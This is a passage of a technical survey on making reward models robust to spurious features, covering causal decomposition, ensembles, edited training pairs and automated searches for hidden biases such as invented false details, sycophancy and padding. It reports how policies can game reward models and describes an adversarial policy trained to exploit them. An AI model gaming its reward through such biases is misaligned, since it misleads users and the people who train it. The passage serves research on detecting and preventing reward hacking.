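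Compression may account for much of the improvement. Without the adversary, accuracy on the planted phrase fell from 70.6 to 67.3 percent, still well above the ordinary reward model's accuracy. Without either KL term, it fell to 46.0 percent, well below the ordinary model's. Compression may weaken the reward model's reliance on the phrase, which the model had also learned to produce before reward training began, but the experiments do not establish this.

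The comparison with InfoRM also needs some caution. The mathematics policy trained with InfoRM often left out the box around its final answer, which the automatic marking required, so its collapse was partly a formatting failure. Yang and colleagues also gave InfoRM's bottleneck its recommended weight of 0.1, a hundred times the weight in CausalRM. They report that CausalRM's accuracy falls when its weight reaches 0.01. A lower weight might have let InfoRM keep more of the information it needed to recognise wrong answers.

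### Recovering the prompt from the response

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different assumption, that quality depends on the prompt and spurious features do not. A good answer to a question about garlic contains plenty of information about garlic, while padding and flattery could appear in an answer to any question. If so, a model trained to recover the prompt from the response should use the relevant content and ignore the rest.

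Their method, CARP, represents each response by the active features u of a sparse autoencoder and trains a linear decoder to predict the prompt's embedding x, a vector that summarises its meaning. The training data contain four responses to each prompt, written in different styles. The decoder minimises the average of

s(x, y) = ‖A·u(y) + b − x‖²,

where A and b are the decoder's weights. A low s means that the prompt is easy to recover. CARP then freezes the decoder and trains the reward model with the loss

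−log σ( r_chosen − r_rejected + k · (s_chosen − s_rejected) ).

CARP fits the sum r + k·s to the annotators' choices, so the reward r becomes the ordinary reward minus k·s. In effect, this penalises responses from which the prompt is hard to recover.

To test the decoder, the researchers had GPT-4o mini rewrite preferred responses to be longer or more sycophantic. The original had the lower s in 87.7 percent of cases. This fell to 79.3 percent with a single response per prompt, and quadrupling the number of prompts raised it only to 83.3 percent, so varying the style of responses helped more than adding prompts. But s distinguished preferred responses from rejected ones no better than chance (48.7 percent), because it measures relevance to the prompt and most rejected responses are also relevant.

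CARP raised the RewardBench accuracy of a nine-billion-parameter reward model from 83.2 to 86.8 percent. RRM, a method that adds altered examples to the training data, reached 85.9 percent. With a two-billion-parameter model, CARP reached 74.5 percent and RRM 75.5. When the reward model chose the best of eight responses, CARP raised the length-controlled win rate from 48.3 to 49.9 percent but did not change the ordinary win rate. CARP also removed nearly all of the larger model's bias about length. Given a longer and a shorter rewrite of the same response, the model's choices split 48 to 52, compared with about 25 to 75 without CARP.

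Safety scores fell from 83.2 to 79.1 percent for the smaller model and from 89.7 to 88.2 percent for the larger. A refusal contains little of the dangerous request it answers, so the method treats the refusal as irrelevant. Lu and colleagues partly solve this problem by switching off the extra term when the preferred response has a much higher s than the rejected one, which affects about 7 percent of the training pairs.

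The decoder had no list of biases, though the features tested were again length and sycophancy. Several known biases depend on the prompt. A user who states an opinion is more likely to get agreement, and a how-to question is more likely to get a numbered list, so agreement and numbered lists both contain information about the prompt and could lower s. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that s may reward a relevant but false answer. A policy might also learn to repeat the question, and choosing among eight responses is too weak a test to rule that out.

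### Averaging several reward models

Ensembles rely on neither environments nor a split representation. A developer trains M reward models on the same data, each with the ordinary preference loss but a different random seed, and combines their scores. A cautious combination is

r(x, y) = mean of r_m(x, y) − λ · variance of r_m(x, y),

which lowers the reward where the models disagree. WARM, which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2024, averages the models' weights instead of their scores, θ = (1/M) Σ θ_m. This works because all the models start from the same pretrained one, and it leaves only a single model to run. On a summarisation task, Ramé and colleagues report that a policy trained with WARM won 79.4 percent of comparisons with one trained on a single reward model. That result measures overall quality and does not isolate any spurious feature, known or unknown.

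Ensembling relies on the reward models agreeing about quality and differing in their errors. Suppose each of ten models has learned an accidental bonus or penalty of 0.2 for some word, with the sign random for each model. Averaging the models reduces the typical size of the error to about 0.06. But if raters slightly favour nautical metaphors and all ten models learn the same bonus of 0.2 for them, averaging leaves that bonus unchanged. The variance term does not reduce it either, because the models agree. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the models often made similar errors.

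It is hard to judge whether causal structure improves on simple averaging, because Lu and colleagues left WARM out of their comparison, since it requires training several reward models, and Yang and colleagues compared CausalRM only with single reward models. Averaging and compression are both weak against features that consistently predict the labels.

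## Edited training examples that need no list of spurious features

A developer can also add training pairs that teach the reward model which attributes make an answer good, without listing the spurious features. If two answers differ only in accuracy, the reward model must use accuracy to tell them apart. If neither answer is relevant to the question, the model should score them alike, however they are formatted. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, argue for this approach on the grounds that only a few attributes determine an answer's quality, while its spurious features may be numerous and unknown.

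Even without a list of spurious features, these methods need some basis for judging quality. RRM uses the match between a response and its prompt, Crome uses a strong language model, and ReCouPLe uses the stated reasons for each choice.

### Responses borrowed from other prompts

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), short for robust reward model, divides the causes of a preference into how well a response answers its prompt and anything that depends on the responses alone, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase. It separates the two by moving responses between prompts.

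Suppose one user asks how long to boil an egg and gets a plain answer, while another asks about tax returns and gets one full of bold type. RRM pairs both answers with the egg question and labels the plain one the winner, then pairs both with the tax question and labels the bold one the winner. Over many such swaps, bold type appears equally often among winners and losers.

For each comparison, the method draws two others at random, which supplies four borrowed responses. It then adds 14 pairs:

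- Each of the prompt's own two responses beats each of the four borrowed ones, which gives eight pairs.
- Any two borrowed responses tie, which gives six.

Liu and colleagues began with 700,000 comparisons. They ran an ordinary reward model on half of the new pairs and kept those where its predicted probability differed from the label by at least 0.2. Adding these to the original comparisons gave them 2.4 million training pairs.

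RRM raised RewardBench accuracy from 80.6 to 84.2 percent. When used to choose the best of 64 answers, it raised the length-controlled win rate from 40.5 to 62.8 percent and shortened the average answer from 2,992 to 1,770 characters. It also chose answers with a planted opening phrase less often than the ordinary model did. But accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 94.6 to 90.6 percent, perhaps because prompt-independent features matter less in mathematics and code. That loss may depend on the data, since RRM improved reasoning accuracy when Srivastava and colleagues trained it on a smaller dataset.

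### Answers edited along the causes of quality

In most of RRM's new pairs, one answer is on the subject and the other is not, which is a crude difference in quality. Crome, the method of Srivastava and colleagues, adds finer ones. Lu and colleagues class RRM as a method that weakens the effect of spurious features and Crome as one that strengthens the effect of what the prompt asks for. Crome has four steps:

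1. A language model, the "oracle", reads a question with two answers and names five attributes that matter for judging them, such as accuracy and completeness. For each attribute, it lists five things that raise or lower it.
2. The oracle makes the chosen answer worse along one attribute at a time, and the rejected answer better, with instructions to leave everything else alone. Crome labels each improved version better than its original and each degraded version worse.
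3. Crome places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them ties.
4. An ordinary reward model screens the new pairs, and Crome drops those that it already gets right with confidence.

One question in the data asks for a table of two possible causes of global warming. The chosen answer explains that greenhouse gases trap heat in the atmosphere. The oracle degraded the answer's accuracy by writing that the gases make the sky brighter and adding similar errors, but it kept the table. One of the ties pairs a question about programming for serial ports with two summaries of the themes of an English Renaissance comedy.

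The training loss is

−Σ log σ(r_better − r_worse) − (λ/2) · Σ [log σ(r₁ − r₂) + log σ(r₂ − r₁)].

The first sum covers the original comparisons and the edited pairs, and the second covers the ties. The tie term is smallest, at 0.69 per pair when λ is 1, if the two scores are equal. It rises to 1.13 if they differ by two units. (The published formula has an extra minus sign before the tie term, which would reward large differences instead.)

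The main experiments used about 60,000 comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the oracle. Besides RewardBench, Srivastava and colleagues used reWordBench, which repeats RewardBench's questions with changes that should not affect the verdict, such as paraphrases and typing errors. They had to rebuild reWordBench from its published description. The table shows accuracy for reward models that score one response at a time.

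| Reward model | RewardBench | reWordBench | Held-out comparisons from UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.1% | 61.5% | 74.6% |
| RRM | 83.5% | 65.7% | 74.8% |
| Crome | 85.5% | 69.8% | 74.0% |

Crome did slightly worse than the ordinary model at predicting choices from its own training source, which would be expected if it had stopped using some features that predict those choices. Its lead over RRM on RewardBench was larger for models that read both responses at once, at 87.8 to 82.5 percent. Giving RRM 50 percent more comparisons, to match the cost of Crome's edits, did not narrow that lead. With 20,000 comparisons from Skywork, a better dataset, Crome led RRM by only 81.6 to 79.7 percent on reWordBench.

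The policies improved less clearly. A policy trained on Crome's choices had a length-controlled win rate of 59.9 percent, compared with 56.2 percent for RRM's policy and 52.4 percent for the ordinary reward model's. Its answers were still almost as long as those of the ordinary model's policy, at 3,445 characters compared with 3,572.

### Reasons as directions

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents ReCouPLe, a method that learns rewards for robot tasks from comparisons that each come with a short reason instead of a list of attributes. In one pair, the robot arm handles a large red cube in the first trajectory and a small blue cube in the second. The first is preferred, and the reason given is that its cube is larger. The large cube is red in every training pair for that task, so the choices alone cannot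 show whether size or colour matters.

A fixed language model turns the task description into a vector θ and the reason into a vector ψ. A trainable encoder turns each trajectory τ into a vector φ(τ), and the reward is φ(τ)ᵀθ. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part along the reason and a remainder:

φ_reason = (φᵀψ / ‖ψ‖²) · ψ, φ_rest = φ − φ_reason.

The reward splits the same way, into r_reason = φ_reasonᵀθ and r_rest = φ_restᵀθ. Training applies the preference loss to r_reason alone and adds a penalty of (r_rest(A) − r_rest(B))² for trajectories A and B. r_reason then has to account for the choice, while the penalty pushes r_rest toward equal values for both trajectories. A looser variant only encourages the difference in r_reason to be larger than the difference in r_rest, which suits data where many reasons matter at once. Both variants limit r_reason's share of the total so it does not absorb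 the whole reward.

Hwang and colleagues tested the learned rewards after swapping the colours. The comparison models had the same tasks and choices but no reasons. The last row uses the looser variant.

| Test with colours swapped | Accuracy without reasons | Accuracy with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up a cube, numerical input, two training tasks | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| Picking up a cube, camera images, two training tasks | 16.7% | 70.7% |
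| Picking up a cube, camera images, four training tasks | 53.3% | 96.0% |
| Pushing a puck, misleading background colour | 36.7% | 79.3% |

With numerical input and four tasks, however, accuracy on pulling a cube fell from 90.7 to 86.0 percent. Removing the penalty on the remainder lowered average accuracy in the two-task setting from 87.2 to 72.6 percent. Reasons were useful even when only a quarter of the pairs had them, with accuracy on picking up a cube still at 78.3 percent.

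However, the reasons did not separate size from colour on their own. The encoder learns which properties of a trajectory to place along ψ, so if every large cube were red, it could place redness there and still satisfy the loss. Here the large cube was red in some tasks and blue in others, and the background colours in the last test also reversed between tasks. The tasks therefore acted as environments. Ordinary training used the same tasks and did worse, so the reasons did help.

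The reasons were also synthetic. Hwang and colleagues used a fixed sentence for the cubes and sampled the other reasons from the components of the true reward, so the experiments do not test whether people accurately report why they chose. They acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or expensive. An annotator who likes long answers but gives clarity as the reason would teach ReCouPLe to associate length with clarity.

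### Features that survive the swaps

RRM and Crome both use ties under unrelated prompts to discourage bonuses for style, but a reward model can fit those ties and still give the bonuses. Suppose 60 percent of chosen responses and 40 percent of rejected ones contain bold type. When only one response in an original comparison has bold type, that response wins 69 percent of the time, which corresponds to a bonus of 0.81. RRM's eight pairs in which the relevant response wins do little to reduce this bonus, because the model can fit them by giving relevance a much larger weight.

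If the bonus applies to every response and RRM keeps all six ties, the best-fitting bonus falls to about 0.11. But the reward model could instead give the full 0.81 only to responses that are relevant to their prompts. That reward fits the ties perfectly and the original comparisons as well as before. A policy that stays on the subject would receive the whole bonus.

Srivastava and colleagues describe much the same outcome as a success. They say training on the ties teaches a reward model that favors bullet points to reward them only in relevant answers. This would stop a well-formatted answer to the wrong question from winning, but a policy can usually answer the right question and still be rewarded for adding bullet points.

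Crome's edited pairs don't directly remove such a bonus either, because it cancels out of the comparison when both versions of an answer have the same formatting. The edits can help indirectly, since a reward model that recognises accuracy can rely less on formatting as a proxy for it. But if annotators simply like bold type, answers that use it will still tend to win in the original comparisons, which both methods keep in the training data.

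RRM's swaps cannot teach a reward model to ignore sycophancy, because sycophancy depends on the prompt as well as the response. When an answer that endorses a user's mistaken view of a tax rule is moved to a question about eggs, it no longer agrees with anything the user said. Liu and colleagues exclude such features by assumption. In their causal graph, only features that depend on the responses alone are spurious, and anything that also depends on the prompt counts as quality.

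Both sets of ablations suggest that ties under unrelated prompts add little robustness. When Liu and colleagues left these ties out, the policy's length-controlled win rate fell only from 52.5 to 51.7 percent, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, rose from 8.31 to 8.44. Srivastava and colleagues compared several kinds of tie, using models that take both responses as input at once. The table shows the gain over RRM in percentage points.

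| Ties added to the edited pairs | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| Two answers under an unrelated question | 5.4 | 8.1 |
| An answer and its paraphrase | 3.3 | 9.9 |
| Two answers with matched content | 3.4 | 12.5 |
| Unrelated question and matched content | 4.6 | 11.3 |

Crome uses ties under an unrelated question because they gave the best accuracy on RewardBench. On reWordBench, which tests more directly whether superficial changes affect the verdict, training with these ties did worse than training without any. The ties that did best on reWordBench kept the original question. The oracle made them by rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content, while trying to preserve the worse answer's style. Because the question stays the same, these ties can in principle cover features that matter only for certain prompts. But Srivastava and colleagues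 found that the rewrites did not match the content perfectly and also changed some spurious features.

### Edits that change more than intended

The global-warming example shows how hard it is to change one attribute at a time. When the oracle improved the rejected answer's accuracy, it also made the answer longer. It added the same sentence about trapped heat in separate edits for completeness and clarity. The oracle then checked its own ten edits to the two answers and rejected only one, an attempt to make an answer more concise.

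Crome compares each edited answer with its original, so it lacks the double rewriting that Reber and colleagues use to cancel a rewriter's side effects. Some side effects still roughly cancel over the dataset. If the oracle always corrects typing errors, for example, the corrected text wins when the edit improved the answer and loses when the edit degraded it. Side effects that differ between improvements and degradations do not cancel. If improved answers tend to be longer and degraded ones shorter, the longer answer usually wins in both cases. Training can tolerate some faulty edits, but consistent ones like these add a spurious correlation to the data.

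Srivastava and colleagues expected some spurious features to change along with the attributes, which is one reason they added the ties. They also checked the edited pairs for three known problems. Differences in length clustered more tightly around zero than in the original comparisons, and improved answers were no more sycophantic than before, according to a GPT-4.1 mini judge. For dangerous requests, 21.3 percent of the improved answers were refusals, compared with 17.2 percent of the original chosen answers, but that difference means little given standard deviations of 13.3 and 9.5 points. These checks cover only features that someone has named, so they cannot rule out other side effects.

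### A list with biases of its own

Crome uses the oracle's list of what counts instead of a list of what to avoid, but the oracle's list can contain spurious features. For the global-warming question, the oracle gave format 15 percent of the total weight and conciseness 10 percent. Format is a reasonable criterion there because the user asked for a table, but the oracle listed a short introductory sentence among the things that improve format. The accepted answer had one, beginning with "Sure", and the rejected answer did not. Elsewhere, Srivastava and colleagues give this kind of polite opening as an example of a spurious feature.

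The instructions may encourage such mistakes. The oracle has access to the annotators' choice of answer when it lists what raises or lowers an attribute, so it may present incidental features of that answer as causes of quality.

The appendix lists the attributes that two oracles, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the smaller Gemma 3, chose for ten questions. Both chose confidence, a known bias of reward models, for a question whose correct answer was that one cannot tell. At least one chose conciseness for four of the ten questions, which complicates Crome's best result on length. When the correct answer was at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one, Crome identified it 83.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.7 percent for RRM. Crome had no instruction to correct for length, but the oracle's attributes sometimes favored shorter answers.

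Srivastava and colleagues offer four pieces of evidence on the oracle's role:

- Replacing its attributes with five that are commonly spurious, including emoji, length and formatting, made the reward model considerably less accurate.
- With Gemma 3 as the oracle, RewardBench accuracy was 85.2 percent instead of 87.8, still above RRM's 82.5.
- The two oracles' lists overlapped by about 3.5 to 3.7 attributes out of five on 50 questions.
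- Crome's reward model scored 87.9 percent on RewardBench, while Gemini scored 85.0 percent when it judged the answers itself.

The last result is good evidence that Crome does more than copy the oracle's verdicts. It does not show that the reward model is free of the oracle's biases, because a model can be more accurate than its teacher and still share its bias toward confident answers. The experiment with spurious attributes confirms that the choice of list matters, so errors in the list are a concern.

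Agreement between oracles is weak evidence that they are right. In *RUBAS* (2026), a study of safety training for AI agents, scoring criteria written by three different language models gave broadly consistent results, but a version revised by people was generally stricter. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), which trains a policy on criteria that a language model wrote, notes that the method can inherit that model's biases.

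*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,147 difficult pairs of responses to compare such criteria directly with human ones. In many pairs, the rejected response was longer, better formatted or more confident. People wrote criteria for each prompt without seeing the responses, a precaution that Crome does not take. Judges were about 27 percentage points more accurate with these criteria than with model-written ones. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tested eleven generators of criteria and found that flawed answers could exploit the generated criteria in 8 to 26 percent of cases.

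It may be possible to close the gap. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) attributes it to models writing criteria that describe a good answer instead of criteria that distinguish it from a worse one. Its method reached 82.8 percent on the same benchmark, compared with 83.1 percent with human criteria. All these studies use the criteria to judge or reward answers, whereas Crome uses them to write training examples, so the gap may be a different size for Crome. Srivastava and colleagues did not try human-written attributes, which would have shown how much the oracle's choices reduced its performance.

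A developer can at least read the oracle's list before training and remove an attribute such as confidence, while a bias inside a network is harder to find and remove. But with five attributes for each of 60,000 prompts, the list has 300,000 entries, so people could check only a sample.

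## Finding spurious features nobody has named

OpenAI learned about its model's references to goblins because an employee happened to notice a few. A search that does not depend on luck needs a source of candidate features and a test of whether each one affects the reward model's score. Testing candidates is easier than finding them, because anyone who can run a reward model can edit a response and score it again. Researchers have found candidates using language models that read scored responses, statistical analysis of preference data, and optimisers that search for responses the reward model scores wrongly.

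### Guesses from a language model

A language model can read a batch of scored responses and guess what the high scorers have in common. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, built a search around such guesses. For a feature A with a short English description, write y₁ for a response that has it and y₀ for the same response without it. The search relies on two measurements:

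R(A) = average of r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)

J(A) = share of pairs in which a judge model prefers y₁, counting ties as half.

The feature is a bias if R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5, meaning that the reward model likes it and the judge does not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge, as a cheaper substitute for people. The reward model was Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. The search has five steps:

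1. The researchers wrote 20 topics, such as requests for a how-to guide or for the assistant's opinion of a politician, and language models expanded each one into a set of prompts.
2. Six open language models, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers.
3. Another language model read several answers to a prompt with their scores and proposed features that set the favoured ones apart. The researchers reversed the scores it received, so that the reward model's favourites appeared to have done badly and their faults would stand out. They also did not mention reward models' biases, in case it simply listed the ones it had read about.
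4. Over five rounds, the search measured R(A) and J(A) for each candidate and kept at most 16 with the best combinations of high R and low J. After each round but the last, a language model wrote four variations on every survivor.
5. The last survivors faced new prompts and a stricter statistical test, and the researchers removed duplicates and anything that people would not find undesirable.

GPT-5 mini did the rewriting during the search. For the later tests, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast each made rewrites, so that one rewriter's quirks alone could not produce a result. The search ended with 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. On a final set of unseen prompts, ten of the 17 candidates met each half of the definition with at least two of the three rewriters. The table shows six of the ten, with the range across rewriters.

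| Feature | Topic of the prompts | Change in reward | Judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Opinions on politics | +1.00 to +1.27 | 2% |
| Quotation from a named official, without a source | Made-up events | +1.10 to +1.29 | 8–18% |
| Claim to learn continuously from interactions | The model's consciousness | +0.57 to +0.95 | 11–12% |
| Suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | +2.46 to +3.20 | 17–26% |
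| Explanations of technical terms in brackets | The model's consciousness | +1.47 to +2.16 | 26–39% |
| Opening claim to offer objective analysis "as an AI" | Opinions on politics | +1.16 to +1.33 | 36–41% |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 1.2 units means the reward model predicts that people will choose the triple-spaced version 77 percent of the time. None of the sampled answers contained triple spaces. One contained a typing error, which led the language model to propose typing errors as a feature. Typing errors lowered the reward, as did a variation with repeated words, but the next variations, extra spacing and then triple spacing, raised it. Several rounds of variation seem to help in general. With the same number of candidates, five rounds did better than three, and three better than one, though the researchers ran each setting only once.

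The effect of triple spaces also depended heavily on the topic. They raised the reward by 2.37 when users wanted support for a conspiracy theory and lowered it by 3.68 when users wanted a work email. The average effect over all 20 topics was only 0.07, so a search over mixed prompts would barely have detected it. Similarly, lists raised the reward by 2.30 for how-to guides but by almost nothing for a broad mixture of prompts.

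One rewrite with an unsourced quotation added a denial from an invented editor to an answer that had said it could not provide information about a newspaper's corrections. The unsourced quotations led the researchers to test a broader feature, which they described themselves: specific, subtly false details about an event that never happened. Such details raised the reward by 2.52, but the judge preferred them only 16 percent of the time. This is more worrying than the spacing result because a policy is far more likely to invent details than to triple its spaces. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may never learn some of these biases, since the text involved may be far from anything it normally writes.

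Some of the ten results are weaker than others, because the requirement of two rewriters out of three applied separately to the reward model and the judge. For two features, advice to gather evidence for a conspiracy theory and descriptions of the mistakes that get wrongdoers caught, only GPT-5 mini's rewrites met both halves of the definition. With Claude Haiku's rewrites, the judge slightly preferred both features, and with Grok's, the reward model did not clearly prefer either.

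The search also did not use the double rewriting that Reber and colleagues recommend. The original answer was usually the version without the feature, so any side effect common to all three rewriters counts towards R(A). In several of the published examples, the rewriter added a sentence to a small model's bare refusal, and the reward may have risen partly because the answer now contained more than "I can't help with that". Wang and colleagues warn that a description may capture only a special case of a broader bias, and recommend reading the pairs.

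Their definition also excludes features on which the judge's preference is neutral. Ending a programming answer with "Hope this helps!" raised the reward by about 0.9 with every rewriter, but the judge's preference was exactly neutral. The phrase therefore didn't meet the definition, even though it is a spurious feature that a policy could easily learn.

To estimate what the search might miss, the researchers planted biases in a reward model, using three features that a program can detect: openings such as "Sure", section headings and lists. One copy of the reward model gave a bonus for the feature, and another copy, acting as the judge, gave a penalty. Random noise stood in for everything else. The language model proposed the planted feature even when the bonus was small compared with the noise. It did best when a good share of the answers had the feature and a good share lacked it.

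That success is only limited reassurance. If the language model can name the feature when the scores carry little information, it is probably relying on what stands out in the text, and these three features are familiar enough to guess. The test also covered only the initial proposals, and each figure comes from ten trials. Wang and colleagues conclude that the search has probably not missed any obvious and pervasive bias. That conclusion doesn't cover features like "goblin", which was neither obvious nor pervasive when OpenAI first checked for it.

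### Training a model to explain the scores

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain a reward model's choices, instead of starting a new search for each batch of responses. The explainer reads a prompt and two responses and names behaviours that might explain why one scored higher. To test a behaviour, the researchers add it to the lower-scoring response and remove it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if adding the behaviour raises the reward and removing it lowers the reward. Passing and failing explanations then become preference data for training the explainer.

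Editing in both directions guards against side effects that are the same each way, such as corrected typing errors, but not against those that reverse with the direction of the edit, such as making the text longer one way and shorter the other. Crome's edits have the same limitation.

Across three reward models and three sizes of explainer, 38 to 48 percent of the trained explainer's suggestions passed in both directions, compared with 35 to 38 percent for GPT-4o without this training and 19 to 23 percent for a method that chose from a fixed list of attributes. If the two edits raised or lowered the score at random and independently, a quarter of the suggestions would pass. So training helps, but more than half of the trained explainer's suggestions still fail, even though many of them probably sound convincing.

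From just 50 pairs of responses, He and colleagues derived six possible biases in a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B:

- padding
- polished or technical language
- restating the user's own context
- widening the scope beyond the question
- assertive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty.

Retraining on examples of the six raised the model's accuracy on a reward-hacking benchmark from 70.2 to 78.7 percent, but the same amount of ordinary preference data had already raised it to 76.2 percent.

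The explainer had no list of biases to choose from, but its training data included a dataset of reward-hacking examples and the pairs in which Bharadwaj and colleagues had exaggerated traits such as length, jargon and flattery. At least the first two of its six discoveries closely resemble those traits. The six may not all be spurious, either. A language model filtered out behaviours that seemed relevant to quality, but one of the remaining six concerns precise statements of uncertainty, which careful readers often want.

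### Turning a reward model into a rubric

Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe a method from OpenAI, ARGO, that looks for a written set of criteria that would lead a language model to make the same choices as the reward model. The aim is to

minimise over rubrics: average of KL(P_reward ‖ P_judge),

where P_reward is the reward model's probability that the first response is better and P_judge is the probability from a language model that follows the rubric. One language model writes candidate rubrics, a second applies them to pairs of responses, and reinforcement learning favours the rubrics whose verdicts come closest to the reward model's.

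Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on those of experts in OpenAI's policies. The rubric for the ordinary users' model ranks relevance and usable content above accuracy, and describes concrete content as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also favors accepting the user's premise and confirming the user's view in a confident tone. The rubric for the experts' model favors short refusals, direct answers and no invented specifics. A third reward model, for the appearance of web pages, ranked content and layout above function, and in one example it gave a higher score to a better-looking page with broken buttons.

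Such a rubric is easy to read, and it covers the reward model's legitimate criteria as well as its biases. But it matched the ordinary users' reward model on only about 76 percent of new comparisons, so it leaves many of the model's choices unexplained. It is also poor at finding rare features. If creature words affected 1 percent of comparisons, a rubric that left them out would lose at most one percentage point of agreement, so the search could easily miss them. Agreement also doesn't prove that the reward model uses the rubric's criteria. Confirming that would require testing it on edited responses, as in the work of Wang and colleagues and of He and colleagues.

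### Features extracted from preference data

A developer can also look for candidate features before training a reward model. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) separates two questions about a preference dataset: how the two responses in a pair tend to differ, and which of those differences predict the annotators' choices. If both responses always use lists, for example, a developer cannot learn from the dataset whether annotators like lists.

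Their method, WIMHF, converts each response into an embedding of 1,536 numbers and subtracts one response's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder then rewrites the difference in terms of 32 features, of which only about four are active for any one pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what sets the responses apart. A second language model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the method drops the feature if the results do not correlate with its activity. For each remaining feature z, a regression estimates its relation to the annotators' choices:

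P(first response preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ),

where ℓ is the difference in word count. Including ℓ keeps the regression from crediting a feature with the effect of length.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. Some of what they found was familiar, such as a preference for structured formatting. Other features would have been hard to guess:

- In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Most of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation. The examples suggest that sustainability was simply irrelevant, as when someone asked for formal outfits and one response recommended thrift shops.
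- In LMArena, the data from Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered the chance by 31 points, often because annotators chose toxic or sexual content over a refusal.
- In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered it by 14 points.

A reward model could learn from the first of these to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it. The datasets also conflict. Jokes helped responses on Reddit and LMArena but hurt them in HH-RLHF, so a developer who combines datasets may create a mix of preferences that no group of annotators holds.

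Movva and colleagues took the 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, reversed their labels and trained a reward model on the result. Accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent (guessing would give 25 percent), and accuracy on the other questions did not change significantly. The method found the pattern, but people had to decide that disliking these refusals was a fault in the labels rather than a preference to respect.

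Some evidence suggests that the features reflect annotators' reasons. In Community Alignment, where some annotators explained their choices, 60 percent of 5,000 explanations mentioned at least one of the four active features, compared with 33 percent for four inactive ones. WIMHF also did better than an earlier method, Inverse Constitutional AI, in which a language model proposes principles after reading individual pairs. Across five datasets, 43 of WIMHF's 50 top features (ten per dataset) significantly predicted the choices, compared with 28 of 50 from the earlier method, which missed LMArena's preference for unsafe content. The principles from Inverse Constitutional AI were usually broader, for example that a response is creative and clear. Many features from each method remained significant when the researchers combined the two, so neither makes the other redundant.

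WIMHF still leaves much unexplained. Its features captured 67 percent of a trained reward model's improvement over chance on average, but only 30 percent on HH-RLHF. Researchers must also choose the number of features. On Community Alignment, expanding the autoencoder from 32 features to 128 raised the number of distinct, well-described ones from 24 to 72. Sycophancy is hard to capture because the embeddings represent the responses without the prompt, and agreement depends on what the user said. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings are unlikely to reveal correctness.

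### From a correlation in the data to a habit in the model

A feature can predict the labels without the trained model using it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests for this in text classifiers. A language model reads training examples without their labels and writes possible shortcuts as one-line programs that return true or false for any text. The method keeps a feature if it is associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another. A language model then edits the feature out of some texts while keeping their meaning the same, and the researchers check whether the classifier's prediction changes.

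In a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, ten features passed the statistical tests. The editing test confirmed nine of them for the classifier BERT and six for RoBERTa, a stronger one. One feature, a pairing of words such as "always" in the first sentence with "never" in the second, multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten in the data, but neither classifier depended on it.

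UNMASK also did fairly well in a test where some of the spurious features were already known. In a collection of online comments, mentions of certain demographic groups correlate with toxicity, and earlier researchers had labelled eight such groups. UNMASK found six of the eight without seeing those labels, but missed "male" and "female". A simpler method ranked single words by how well they predicted toxicity, and its top ten were all insults.

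Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the statistical part on RewardBench 2. In the safety questions, an apologetic refusal multiplied the odds of the associated label by 161. In the questions on staying focused, rejected responses were more often long and formatted. In the instruction-following questions, none of the 95 candidate features passed the statistical test. The analysis involved no reward model, so these are only correlations, but they matter for anyone who uses the benchmark because a reward model that penalises length could do well on the focus questions for the wrong reason.

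Sparse autoencoders trained on a reward model's own activations might close the gap between data and model, since their features would come from the model itself. Wang and colleagues tried to find undesirable features of this kind that raised the reward. They say only that their first experiments "were not as fruitful" as the language-model search, and give no figures. Sun and colleagues used such features successfully against formatting bias, but they could identify the relevant features using pairs that differed only in formatting. Finding the features behind a known bias is easier than recognising an unknown bias among thousands of features.

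### Optimising against the reward model

An optimiser can find a reward model's mistakes without any description of them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a policy to write responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores poorly. Let r₁ be the reward model under attack, r₂ the other one, and T(x) the average score that r₁ gives to ordinary responses to prompt x. The attacking policy receives

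r₁ − λr₂ if r₁ > T(x), and r₁ − C otherwise.

With the constant C, any response that r₁ scores below average counts as a failure. The weight λ is greater than one (between 8 and 12 in the experiments), so the policy gains most from text that r₂ scores very low.

The attack found a different flaw in each of three leading reward models. It counted as successful when the reward model scored the policy's response above an ordinary one but the judge did not.

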